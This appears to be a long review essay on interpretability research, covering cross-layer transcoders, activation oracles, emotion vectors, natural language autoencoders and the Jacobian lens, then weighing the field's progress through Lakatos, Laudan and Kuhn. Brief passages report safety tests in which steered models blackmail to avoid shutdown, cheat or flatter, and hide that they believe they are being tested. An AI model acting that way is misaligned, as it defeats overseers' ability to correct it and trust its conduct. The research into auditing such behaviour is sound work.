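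For the patches, each layer's features mainly explained that layer's own output. In the Gemma graphs that Lange and colleagues examined, by contrast, nearly all of the CLT's contribution came from the first two layers. The groups measured contribution differently, but the image results suggest that a CLT's earliest features don't always account for most of its contribution. The summary token drew on many layers, which could mean that the model gathers information gradually or that the CLT skips steps. The contribution scores can't distinguish the two.

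### Reading activations without a dictionary

Anthropic's own publications became more varied. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the team's news feed, lists a July 2025 post on an alternative to transcoders that uses a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Over the next four months, the team published short notes on personas, in-context learning, visual features and "harm pressure", and longer papers on the geometry of a counting task and on whether models can report their internal states.

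In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, including several Anthropic researchers, tried having one language model answer questions about another's activations. An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a prompt containing a question in ordinary English and a placeholder for each activation vector, then add the vectors to the oracle's residual stream at the placeholder positions.

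Researchers train the oracle on three tasks: answering questions about the hidden instructions a model was following, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the token an activation came from. The last task needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much training data as they like.

The researchers tested oracles on models with hidden knowledge or behaviour. One model was trained to give clues about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers gave the oracle this model's activations and asked, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, even though they had trained only on activations from the original model, before it was taught a secret.

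Anthropic presented oracles as a complement to its "mainline approach" of working out a model's mechanisms. Oracles answer only the questions people think to ask, while an SAE can, in principle, reveal something nobody was looking for. An oracle might also make inferences that the model didn't. Suppose the model represents several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. A capable oracle could infer this from those facts and report it as something the model already represented.

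*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also supports this worry. It reports that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to check, and confidently made things up when pressed for details. It adds that some apparent successes may come from recovering and paraphrasing the nearby text, which is close to what the oracles were trained to do.

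*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) used a much simpler unit, a single residual-stream vector for each emotion. The researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents particular emotions, so they needed a direction for each one, not a complete dictionary. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. To compute each vector, they averaged the residual stream over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed directions that vary strongly in neutral text.

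The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Other vectors affected how often the model cheated on tasks, flattered users or resorted to blackmail.

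These experiments are good evidence that the directions influence behaviour. But an averaged vector includes anything else that the stories for one emotion share, and Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some of this probably remains. The method also finds only concepts that researchers name in advance, so it would not have found the SAE feature for base64 strings that decode into ordinary text.

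The following month, the team replaced the SAE's list of active features with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic scores the pair on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

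A natural language autoencoder, like an SAE, is meant to rebuild a vector from a compressed description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training. However, the score rewards any text that helps the second model rebuild the vector, even if some statements in it are false. Anthropic used the method in safety testing before releasing a model. In *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the news site Noqta identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

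The same month, Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for exploring attention heads, the main unit of analysis in its 2021 work. By June, the version on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### CLT features for steering, SAE features for audits

Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner returned to CLT features in Anthropic's May 2026 update. They wanted to solve the practical problem that two features can look almost identical but have different effects. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active in its middle layers. Both responded to similar text and promoted similar words, but only one changed the answer from green to red when suppressed.

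The researchers could tell the two "green" features apart by the later features that each one feeds. They ranked these connections by the adjusted virtual weights that Ameisen and colleagues had used. One "green" feature led to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other led to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. Suppressing the hex feature did not affect the model's answer to the grass question, but when the question was about green's hex value, it changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

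Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one, and varied the information they gave it. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
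|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual ways of labelling a feature were barely better than guessing here. The researchers deliberately picked features that look alike, so labels should work better on typical features. Still, a label based on the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature does. Downstream connections improved the guesses only modestly, and 10 groups is a small sample.

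They also tried this on a safety test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Of these, only that feature made the model blackmail when amplified.

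A month later, the team's June update on SAEs mentioned that the team had used SAE features in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's safety report. Researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. The update describes a typical audit, in which researchers find a worrying conversation, identify the important features in it, and use them to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs.

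Conversations are long, however, and an SAE describes every token separately. If 50 features are active per token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE on the averages, which would reduce the total for the same reply to 50 activations.

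They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Der and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two SAEs more broadly. In 77% of cases, it chose the turn-averaged features as the better full description of a turn. But when it had to identify a turn among ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging loses detail, which may be acceptable for deciding which conversations to examine but makes it poorly suited to tracing a computation token by token.

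### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a unit of analysis based on directions in the residual stream that tend to make particular words more likely, immediately or later in the text. The team found these directions with a tool called the Jacobian lens.

The researchers start with the residual stream at one layer and calculate how a small change to it would affect the last layer, at the same position and at every later one. On a single prompt, this effect depends on both the concept present and what the model is doing with it. They average over many positions in 1,000 texts to isolate the concept's general effect. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and they apply it to a residual stream vector *x* as follows:

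word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J*x*))

Here W_U is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and treats a middle layer as though it were the last. The Jacobian lens gives clearer results in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently than in the last layer. It also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer, so researchers don't need to train a dictionary or label features.

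Most of the examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers told it to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. They then swapped the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers.

The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in some theories of the mind, which holds the few things a person is consciously aware of. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes these as things a person can talk about, control and use in deliberate reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

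To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers made a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then repeated the swapping experiment with each part scaled to the same strength. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. The size of this gap suggests that most of a concept's representation has little direct influence on what the model reports, although some difference is expected because the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

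The J-space describes the residual stream much less completely than an SAE is meant to. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, and the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers therefore used SAE features as an independent check. They found that MLP blocks amplify SAE features more strongly when the features lie close to the J-space. In some layers, the blocks amplified the closest SAE features even more than the lens's own directions. The researchers suggest that these features may match the model's real workspace better, because an SAE isn't limited to single-token concepts.

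In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. Removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Because the lens finds words a model is disposed to output, it is better suited to this kind of audit than to explaining how the model computed something.

### Units in use

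Researchers chose units of analysis to suit particular tasks, and several remained in use at the same time. The table also includes Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison from October 2026.

| Date | Work | Unit | Model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, circuit-tracer | PLT features, later also CLT features | Gemma, Llama and other open models | Attribution graphs |
| 2025 | Goodfire | CLT features | GPT-2 Small | Test on a known mechanism |
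| December 2025 | Karvonen and colleagues | Answers about activations | Three open models, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Finding hidden knowledge |
| April 2026 | Sofroniew and colleagues | Averaged emotion vectors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Effects of emotion concepts |
| April 2026 | Lin and colleagues, on OpenMOSS | Transcoder and attention features | Qwen3-1.7B | Graphs that include attention |
| 2026 | Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLT features | CLIP | Contribution of each layer |
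| May 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Written descriptions | Claude | Audits |
| May 2026 | Goel and colleagues | CLT features and their connections | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the blackmail test | Predicting the effects of steering |
| June 2026 | Der and colleagues | Turn-averaged SAE features | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Summarizing conversations |
| July 2026 | *Verbalizable Representations* | Jacobian lens directions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Reading unspoken reasoning |
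| October 2026 | Shabalin and Piotrowski | PLT features and neurons | Gemma 3 4B and other open models | Checking transcoders |

Anthropic appears not to have published a full account of a CLT for any Claude model newer than 3.5 Haiku. The blackmail experiment suggests the team has a feature dictionary for Haiku 4.5, and the rest of that note is about CLT features. But the note doesn't give the dictionary's size, training data or reconstruction error, so outsiders can't tell whether CLTs have become more accurate on newer models or how much of those models' computation they still fail to capture.

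## Whether the change stayed within one research program

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether scientists have improved a theory or replaced it. He looked at a series of theories and asked which assumptions its supporters protected while they changed the rest. By this standard, the move from sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders was a change within one research program, because the assumptions that make either tool worth building did not change. The evidence that the move was also progress in Lakatos's sense is weaker.

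### Lakatos's account

On a simple reading of Karl Popper, scientists should reject a theory once a reliable observation contradicts it. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, objected that every theory faces counterexamples from the start, so scientists who followed this rule would have no theories left.

Lakatos divided a research program into a hard core, the assumptions its members decide not to give up, and a protective belt, the other assumptions they need to make predictions. When a prediction fails, they blame the belt and change or even replace it. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They later found the planet, Neptune. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) calls this a textbook case of a progressive program.

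A program also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the protective belt. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. This broke his own third law, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, made the balls spin, and let the planets attract each other. He made the early changes because of theory rather than new data, and he must have known his first models were false.

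Scientists could use a protected core to excuse any failure, so Lakatos added a test. A change is progressive if the new theory predicts more than the old one and some of the extra predictions turn out to be right. These confirmations need only come occasionally, as long as each new theory predicts more than the last. A change is degenerating if it only rewords the theory to fit the failure.

### Sorting the team's assumptions

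No published study appears to have applied Lakatos's full scheme to mechanistic interpretability. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) comes closest, but it applies the scheme to research that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability's core assumptions are often implicit and that its researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should examine its assumptions and concepts as well as its models. For now, one has to infer the field's core assumptions from what its researchers do.

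Anthropic's core has three good candidates: superposition, the idea that a model's computation consists of sparse features that people can interpret, and the plan of finding features first and then circuits. The belt contains the choices involved in building a dictionary:

| Choice | October 2023 | May 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations read | Neuron outputs in one MLP block | Residual stream at the middle layer | Residual stream entering each MLP block |
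| Target predicted | The same activations | The same activations | MLP outputs |
| Layers a feature writes to | One | One | Its own and all later ones |
| Sparsity penalty | Sum of activations | Activations weighted by decoder length | Same weighting, capped with tanh |

All four choices changed, two of them between the two SAE papers, but the three core assumptions stayed the same. CLTs depend on those assumptions as much as SAEs do. The sparsity penalty in CLTs would serve little purpose if most features mattered on every token, and CLTs write to many layers because the team believes models spread features across layers.

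The sequence also looks planned. Anthropic had tried predicting MLP outputs before it published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Templeton and colleagues already regarded transcoders as the ideal. The problem with SAEs was theoretical, as it was with Newton's model of a fixed sun. Even perfect SAEs would have had nonlinear links between them, so researchers could see without a failed experiment that SAEs would not be enough.

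The team's response to failures is better evidence of a protected core. Ameisen and colleagues call the computation that their CLTs miss "dark matter". To reduce it, they suggest larger dictionaries, a more flexible architecture, more end-to-end training, fine-tuning on the kinds of text under study, and tracing backwards from error nodes. Each suggestion changes the dictionary or the graph but leaves in place the assumption that all of the computation consists of sparse, interpretable features.

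Lakatos would not have objected to researchers keeping the program's core assumptions. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023), which applies his ideas to astronomy, notes that he thought scientists were right to be reluctant to give up such a core. Error nodes are a weak part of the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, though, because they fill gaps without predicting anything. Still, Lakatos allowed a program to have unexplained anomalies if its members treated them as real problems, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

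One objection is that the team never sounded committed to superposition. Templeton and colleagues considered the hypothesis useful but little tested, and thought it quite plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes rather than single directions.

For Lakatos, however, a research program's core depends on a decision about how to work rather than on belief. He cites the philosopher John Watkins's observation that a person can reject a doctrine as fact and still follow it as a rule for research. Tom Henighan took much the same position when he compared superposition to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful though false.

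### The choices the authors expected to last

Later work affected both the choices that Ameisen and colleagues thought robust and those they had made for convenience.

| Choice in March 2025 | Authors' view | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features instead of neurons | Robust | Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced predictions better with a layer's most active neurons and a linear correction |
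| Transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs | Robust | Kamath and colleagues returned to SAEs to explain attention |
| Cross-layer instead of per-layer transcoders | Robust | Many outside groups preferred per-layer ones |
| Linear links, with attention frozen | Robust | The July 2025 graphs gave up linear links through MLP blocks |
| All attention routes combined in one edge | Convenient | The July 2025 graphs separated the heads |
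| No account of why heads attend where they do | Convenient | QK attributions added one |
| Training only for accuracy and sparsity | Convenient | Researchers tried other objectives, with mixed results |

The choices made for convenience changed in the directions the team had suggested, as one would expect of a program with a positive heuristic. But each of the supposedly robust choices has since had an exception, and the team itself departed from two of them within four months.

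This suggests that all four robust choices belong in the protective belt, though it doesn't refute the original list, because its authors allowed for other solutions to the same problems. The problems have lasted longer than the solutions. Ameisen and colleagues admit, for example, that linear links don't entirely remove the difficulty of dividing credit among interacting parts. Some of the difficulty may reappear as longer paths through the graph, some goes into the frozen attention patterns, and shortcuts that the CLT takes but the model doesn't may hide some of it.

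The researchers describe reverse engineering as four steps: breaking a network into components, describing the components, working out how they interact, and validating the result. None of these steps depends on a particular kind of dictionary, so even the radically different decomposition that the researchers thought might prove best could still share this core method.

### Whether modelling computation changed the core

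The argument for a deeper break is that transcoder features describe what the model computes, not just what it represents, so they can be wrong in a way that SAE features could not. An SAE feature for French legal texts is a fair description as long as the residual stream contains that information, but a transcoder feature for them is wrong if the MLP block handles French and law separately. Chris Olah called the move from representation to computation a radical change that he had underappreciated.

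Lakatos discussed a similar change in the meaning of a central concept. In 1815, the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as 1. Prout's followers blamed chlorine's measured weight of 35.5 on impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods, but the measured weight stayed the same.

Prout's followers had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school later showed that some elements behave identically in every chemical reaction but can be separated by physical methods. This changed the meaning of "pure", because a sample could pass every chemical test and still be a mixture. Lakatos called this step revolutionary but treated it as an expansion of Prout's program, not the start of a new one. The standard for what counts as an error in applying a concept can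 therefore change while the research program continues.

The comparison with Prout works only if an older claim survived the change, as his claim that atomic weights are whole numbers did. In interpretability, the surviving claim is that features connect to form circuits. Olah and colleagues made this claim in 2020, three years before Anthropic's first SAE paper, so the study of computation was part of the program from the beginning.

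*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field so that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it concerns the model itself, refers to real things inside it, makes testable predictions, and identifies a step-by-step causal chain. A list of SAE features doesn't identify such a chain, however clear the features are. By this definition, transcoders brought the team closer to the kind of explanation the program had always required.

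Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, also places SAEs and circuit tracing in the same period, though he uses Thomas Kuhn's idea of paradigms. He thinks the foundations might change through parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights and is the approach behind Goodfire's VPD. Parameter decomposition would make mechanisms the basic units and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

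Sharkey's own team develops parameter decomposition methods, so he has a stake in where to draw the line between them and sparse dictionary methods. He says that they don't yet amount to a new period. But he has a good reason for separating the two. The parts in a parameter decomposition must add up to the model's original weights, whereas nothing limits how many features a sparse dictionary can have. In this respect, a CLT is much closer to an SAE than to VPD.

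The move to studying computation therefore changed what counts as evidence for a feature, but it did not require the team to give up any of the three core assumptions.

### Which findings were new

For a change to be progressive, it must also lead to new facts. In his 1968 paper, Lakatos counts a fact as new if the previous theory did not entail it. A stricter test would also require that nobody already knew it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a version that is easier to apply. They distinguish an explanation's accuracy, or how well it fits the data available when researchers made it, from its fruitfulness, or how well it fits data they could not yet see. This resembles the difference between a machine-learning model's training and test scores.

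Attribution graphs are hard to score this way, because researchers usually build a graph from one prompt and test it on the same prompt. An intervention does produce new data, but it says little about other prompts. The main findings for Claude 3.5 Haiku differ in how much they owe to the newer method:

| Finding | What other methods could show | What circuit tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku adds numbers using separate rough and exact paths | Earlier researchers had found both kinds of heuristic | How the heuristics connect |
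| Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin | SAEs had found the intermediate concepts for a similar question in Claude 3 Sonnet | The order of the steps |
| Haiku considers a rhyme before writing the line | An SAE at the right layer could probably have found the planned word | A way to trace the word's causes and effects |

The addition case fails the stricter test, at least for the heuristics themselves, which Nikankin and colleagues had already found. Ameisen and colleagues describe their contribution as turning that "Bag of Heuristics" into a "Graph of Heuristics".

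But SAEs could not have supplied the links in that graph in the same form, because only the CLT's direct weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. The team could therefore start from one addition problem and predict which features would be connected in other addition problems. In the 18-layer model, it mapped the connections between 2,931 features involved in two-digit addition and reported that most made sense. This expands what the theory predicts, although judging whether a connection makes sense is a weaker test than changing one feature and measuring the effect on the other.

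The order of steps from Dallas to Austin is less clear-cut. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already used SAEs to estimate links between layers in a much smaller model, so transcoders were not the only way to find such a chain. Transcoders made the links in the chain exact for a given prompt, apart from the frozen parts of the model. The rhyme finding was a new fact about Haiku, but an SAE reads whatever is in the residual stream, and researchers could have used one to suppress "rabbit" too.

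The most surprising result came four months later, when the team found attention heads that respond to whether a colour matches a banana, a mechanism it had not expected. This is a good candidate for a new fact by either test, but the researchers found it using SAE features, so it supports the research program more than it supports CLTs.

The program's predictions have grown faster than the evidence for them. An attribution graph predicts how each feature affects every other feature and by how much, which is far more than a list of SAE features predicts. Experiments have confirmed many of the broad effects, but the detailed predictions become poor after several layers. This record meets Lakatos's standard, which requires only occasional confirmation. It also comes close to meeting the standard of Ameisen and colleagues, who judge a method by how far it produces valid hypotheses about a model's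 behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a harder test, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation should be difficult to alter without making it worse. They score an explanation E as follows:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises this score. How CLTs compare with per-layer transcoders depends on how one measures complexity. CLTs do better if one counts the steps in a graph, because their paths are shorter, but worse if one counts parameters for the same number of features, because each feature writes to more layers.

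Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams that studied the same task and gave explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. The CLT and per-layer graphs for Copenhagen and Denmark raise the same problem. Both trace the prompt to the right answer, and researchers have no agreed rule for choosing between them.

### Laudan's research traditions

*Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) points out that a Lakatosian program can't revise its core and remain the same program. The philosopher Larry Laudan thought this too rigid, and in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he proposed research traditions instead. A tradition is a set of general assumptions about what exists in a field and how to study it. Its members treat some of these assumptions as essential at any one time, but that set can change gradually.

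One of interpretability's central assumptions, the linear representation hypothesis, is already changing. In its strong form, it holds that directions are the best way to represent every concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses. The survey finds support for a weaker form and calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

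If researchers came to describe numbers in a model as points on a spiral instead of as separate directions, a strict follower of Lakatos would have to say either that single directions were never part of the core or that a new program had begun. Laudan could say that a single tradition had revised one of its assumptions. He could say the same if VPD replaced CLTs, even though Sharkey regards that as a change of foundations.

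Laudan instead measured progress by how many important problems a tradition has solved and how many remain, whether or not the solutions reveal new facts. By this measure, the work on addition counts fully as progress, because it connects heuristics that researchers had found separately.

However, Laudan's measure also counts losses. He considered an unsolved problem especially damaging when a rival had already solved it. Induction was such a problem in March 2025, because researchers had already explained it in small models. The July graphs solved it but lost the linear links through MLP blocks. Mechanistic faithfulness also became a serious problem only once the features were meant to describe computation.

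Laudan would probably call the change progress on balance, but that depends on which problems matter most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on practical tasks as one kind of fruitfulness. One contributor to the forum discussion *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging research by such tasks leaves less room for work that aims at understanding. Someone who wants to know how a model reaches its answers will see a larger gain from CLTs than someone who cares mainly about auditing models, because SAE features are still useful for auditing.

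Laudan's account fits the history more easily than Lakatos's, partly because it rules out less. If any assumption can change as long as it changes slowly, knowing that two methods belong to one tradition is little help in judging whether the findings of the first still hold.

### What would end the program

Some critics reject the program's hard core. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work have failed to give insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a "flawed foundational assumption". If they are right, better dictionaries won't help, because every change since 2023 has been to the protective belt.

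Lakatos thought that criticism and failed predictions could end a program only if scientists also had a better alternative, one that predicts more and has some of its additional predictions confirmed. Recognizing such an alternative can take a long time. By his account, scientists accepted Kepler's elliptical orbits as decisive evidence for Newton over Descartes only about 100 years after Newton had claimed they were.

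VPD comes closest to being a rival among the methods that decompose a whole model. It makes different assumptions about what the basic parts are, but Goodfire tested it on a much smaller model than Haiku. By Lakatos's standard, to replace CLTs it would have to account for what Anthropic found in Haiku using CLTs and predict something that CLTs could not.

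## Whether there was a settled recipe to undercut

A settled recipe is a procedure that others can apply without reopening its basic choices. A research program can protect its core assumptions without having one. Anthropic's change of unit could undercut a settled recipe only if the field had one, or if researchers had led others to believe it did.

### What researchers claimed

Anthropic came closest to claiming a settled recipe in October 2023, when it said the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. But in the accompanying paper, Bricken and colleagues admitted they had no systematic way to tell whether their features were good.

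A footnote in Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) refers to "the standard training recipe for SAEs", which fixes the length of every feature's output direction at 1. Paulo and Belrose credit this rule to Bricken and colleagues. Anthropic had dropped it by April 2024, nine months before their paper, and considered this its most important change to SAE training since October 2023. The footnote may well describe how other groups trained SAEs, but it covers only one detail of one tool, much less than a recipe for explaining a model would.

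The team was usually cautious. In its April 2024 updates, Anthropic said that it had not separately tested every decision in its new training setup and had chosen some starting values "in an unprincipled way".

A year later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared features to cells in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They warned against taking the comparison literally, because cells are well defined, whereas the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. They estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

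The lack of a settled recipe makes some of Lindsey and colleagues' results on poems hard to interpret. They found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have had no feature for the planned word. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right. If they knew how often a CLT misses features like this, a missing feature would be evidence about whether Haiku had planned.

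### Exemplars without a recipe

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues called interpretability a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning one whose researchers have not yet agreed on basic theories and methods. They thought this made its work hard to judge. Researchers with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks, while those who study how people use computers wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested a third standard, that of natural science, which would mean investigating a network empirically, much like an organism. Lindsey and colleagues still called the field pre-paradigmatic in 2025.

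Lee Sharkey disagrees, arguing in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already believed that brains spread representations over many neurons. They also looked for the stimuli that excite a neuron most and disabled parts of the brain to see what changed. Sharkey grants that one could still call interpretability pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to struggle for acceptance.

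He divides the field's history into two waves, the first based on neurons and the second on sparse dictionaries, and thinks the second entered a crisis in 2025. The first unsolved problem he lists for it is the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. He disagrees with Lindsey and colleagues about whether the field has a paradigm, but agrees with them that its basic unit is poorly defined.

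The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He thought that scientists learn a field less from its definitions than from exemplars, which are solved problems that they copy when they face new ones. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he described a series of solutions, each modeled on an earlier one. Galileo showed that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he saw a pendulum's swing in the same way. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's solution to work out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank.

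By this standard, interpretability had exemplars early on. Olah and colleagues pointed out that none of their seven arguments for curve detectors was specific to curves. With some adjustment, they could apply all seven to neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, a feature they had not expected to find.

Language model researchers also reuse solved problems, which lets them check a new tool against a known answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien used neurons to explain how GPT-2 Small picks a later year to complete a date range. Dunefsky and colleagues then studied the same task with transcoders, and Goodfire studied it with CLTs. The new tools did not always give a clearer answer, since none of the five CLT features Goodfire described applies the "greater than" rule in general.

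An exemplar shows researchers what a good explanation looks like without fixing how to find the next one. Anthropic changed much of that procedure between 2023 and 2025:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | SAE | SAE | Crosscoder | CLT | SAEs, to explain attention |
| Activations read | Neuron outputs in one MLP block | Residual stream at the middle layer | Residual stream at every layer | Residual stream entering each MLP block | Residual stream at each layer |
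| Target predicted | The same activations | The same activations | The same activations, at every layer | MLP outputs | The same activations |
| Layers a feature spans | One | One | All | Its own and all later ones | One |
| Activation function and penalty | ReLU, sum of activations | ReLU, activations weighted by decoder length | ReLU, activations weighted by decoder lengths added over layers | JumpReLU, weighted activations capped with tanh | Sparse features in each layer |
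| Main measures of success | Blind ratings of clarity, prediction loss recovered | Clarity, training loss, effects of steering | Loss compared with separate SAEs, active features for the whole model | Agreement with the original's outputs, replacement score, perturbation tests | Influence of error nodes, effects of changing attention scores |

The July 2025 and May 2024 columns have the same target and the same number of layers spanned by a feature, so the team did not simply replace each tool with the next. But the measures of success changed every time, so it is hard to say how much better any tool was than the one before.

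### Scores that researchers cannot compare

Comparing results is difficult even within a single method. Anthropic warned in April 2024 that losses from SAEs with different sparsity settings are not comparable, because the setting λ is part of the loss. Counting active features also has problems. In some cases, when the team trained an SAE with half as many features for twice as long, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty changed by less than 1%, but the number of active features fell by 30%.

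Scores also depend on where in the model the SAE reads. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 features, λ at 5 and the same number of training steps on three sets of activations:

| Activations | Active features per token | Normalized reconstruction error | Share of prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block, one-layer model | 39 | 0.07 | 96% |
| MLP block, four-layer model | 70 | 0.13 | 93% |
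| Residual stream, four-layer model | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of different totals, so the slightly higher figure for the MLP block doesn't show that its SAE was better. Suppose that deleting the MLP block raises the model's loss by 0.2, and deleting the whole residual stream raises it by 5. An SAE that recovers 93% of the first increase leaves the loss 0.014 too high, while one that recovers 90% of the second leaves it 0.5 too high. The second error is about 36 times larger, although the percentages are only three points apart.

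The same SAE can score differently depending on the baseline it is compared with. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) reports that its smallest SAE for GPT-2 Small recovered 91.5% of the loss caused by setting the activations to zero, but 87.6% of the loss caused by replacing them with their average.

An SAE's error on the residual stream and a CLT's error on MLP outputs also measure different things, which adds to these difficulties. Ameisen and colleagues introduced many of their circuit measures themselves and compared CLTs with SAEs only in passing. They found CLTs at least as cost-effective as per-layer transcoders, and wrote that CLTs were "presumably" also at least as cost-effective as per-layer SAEs, which have as many parameters as per-layer transcoders.

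The team would not regard the lack of a common score as fatal. It had argued in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that researchers in a young field don't yet know which statistics to use, and that familiar-looking numbers can hide the complexity they want to study. Lindsey and colleagues think the best test of a method, as with a microscope, is what researchers discover with it. That test is reasonable for choosing what to work on next, but it gives outsiders little help in checking whether the field has progressed, because the researchers who make the discoveries also choose which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies are a biased sample.

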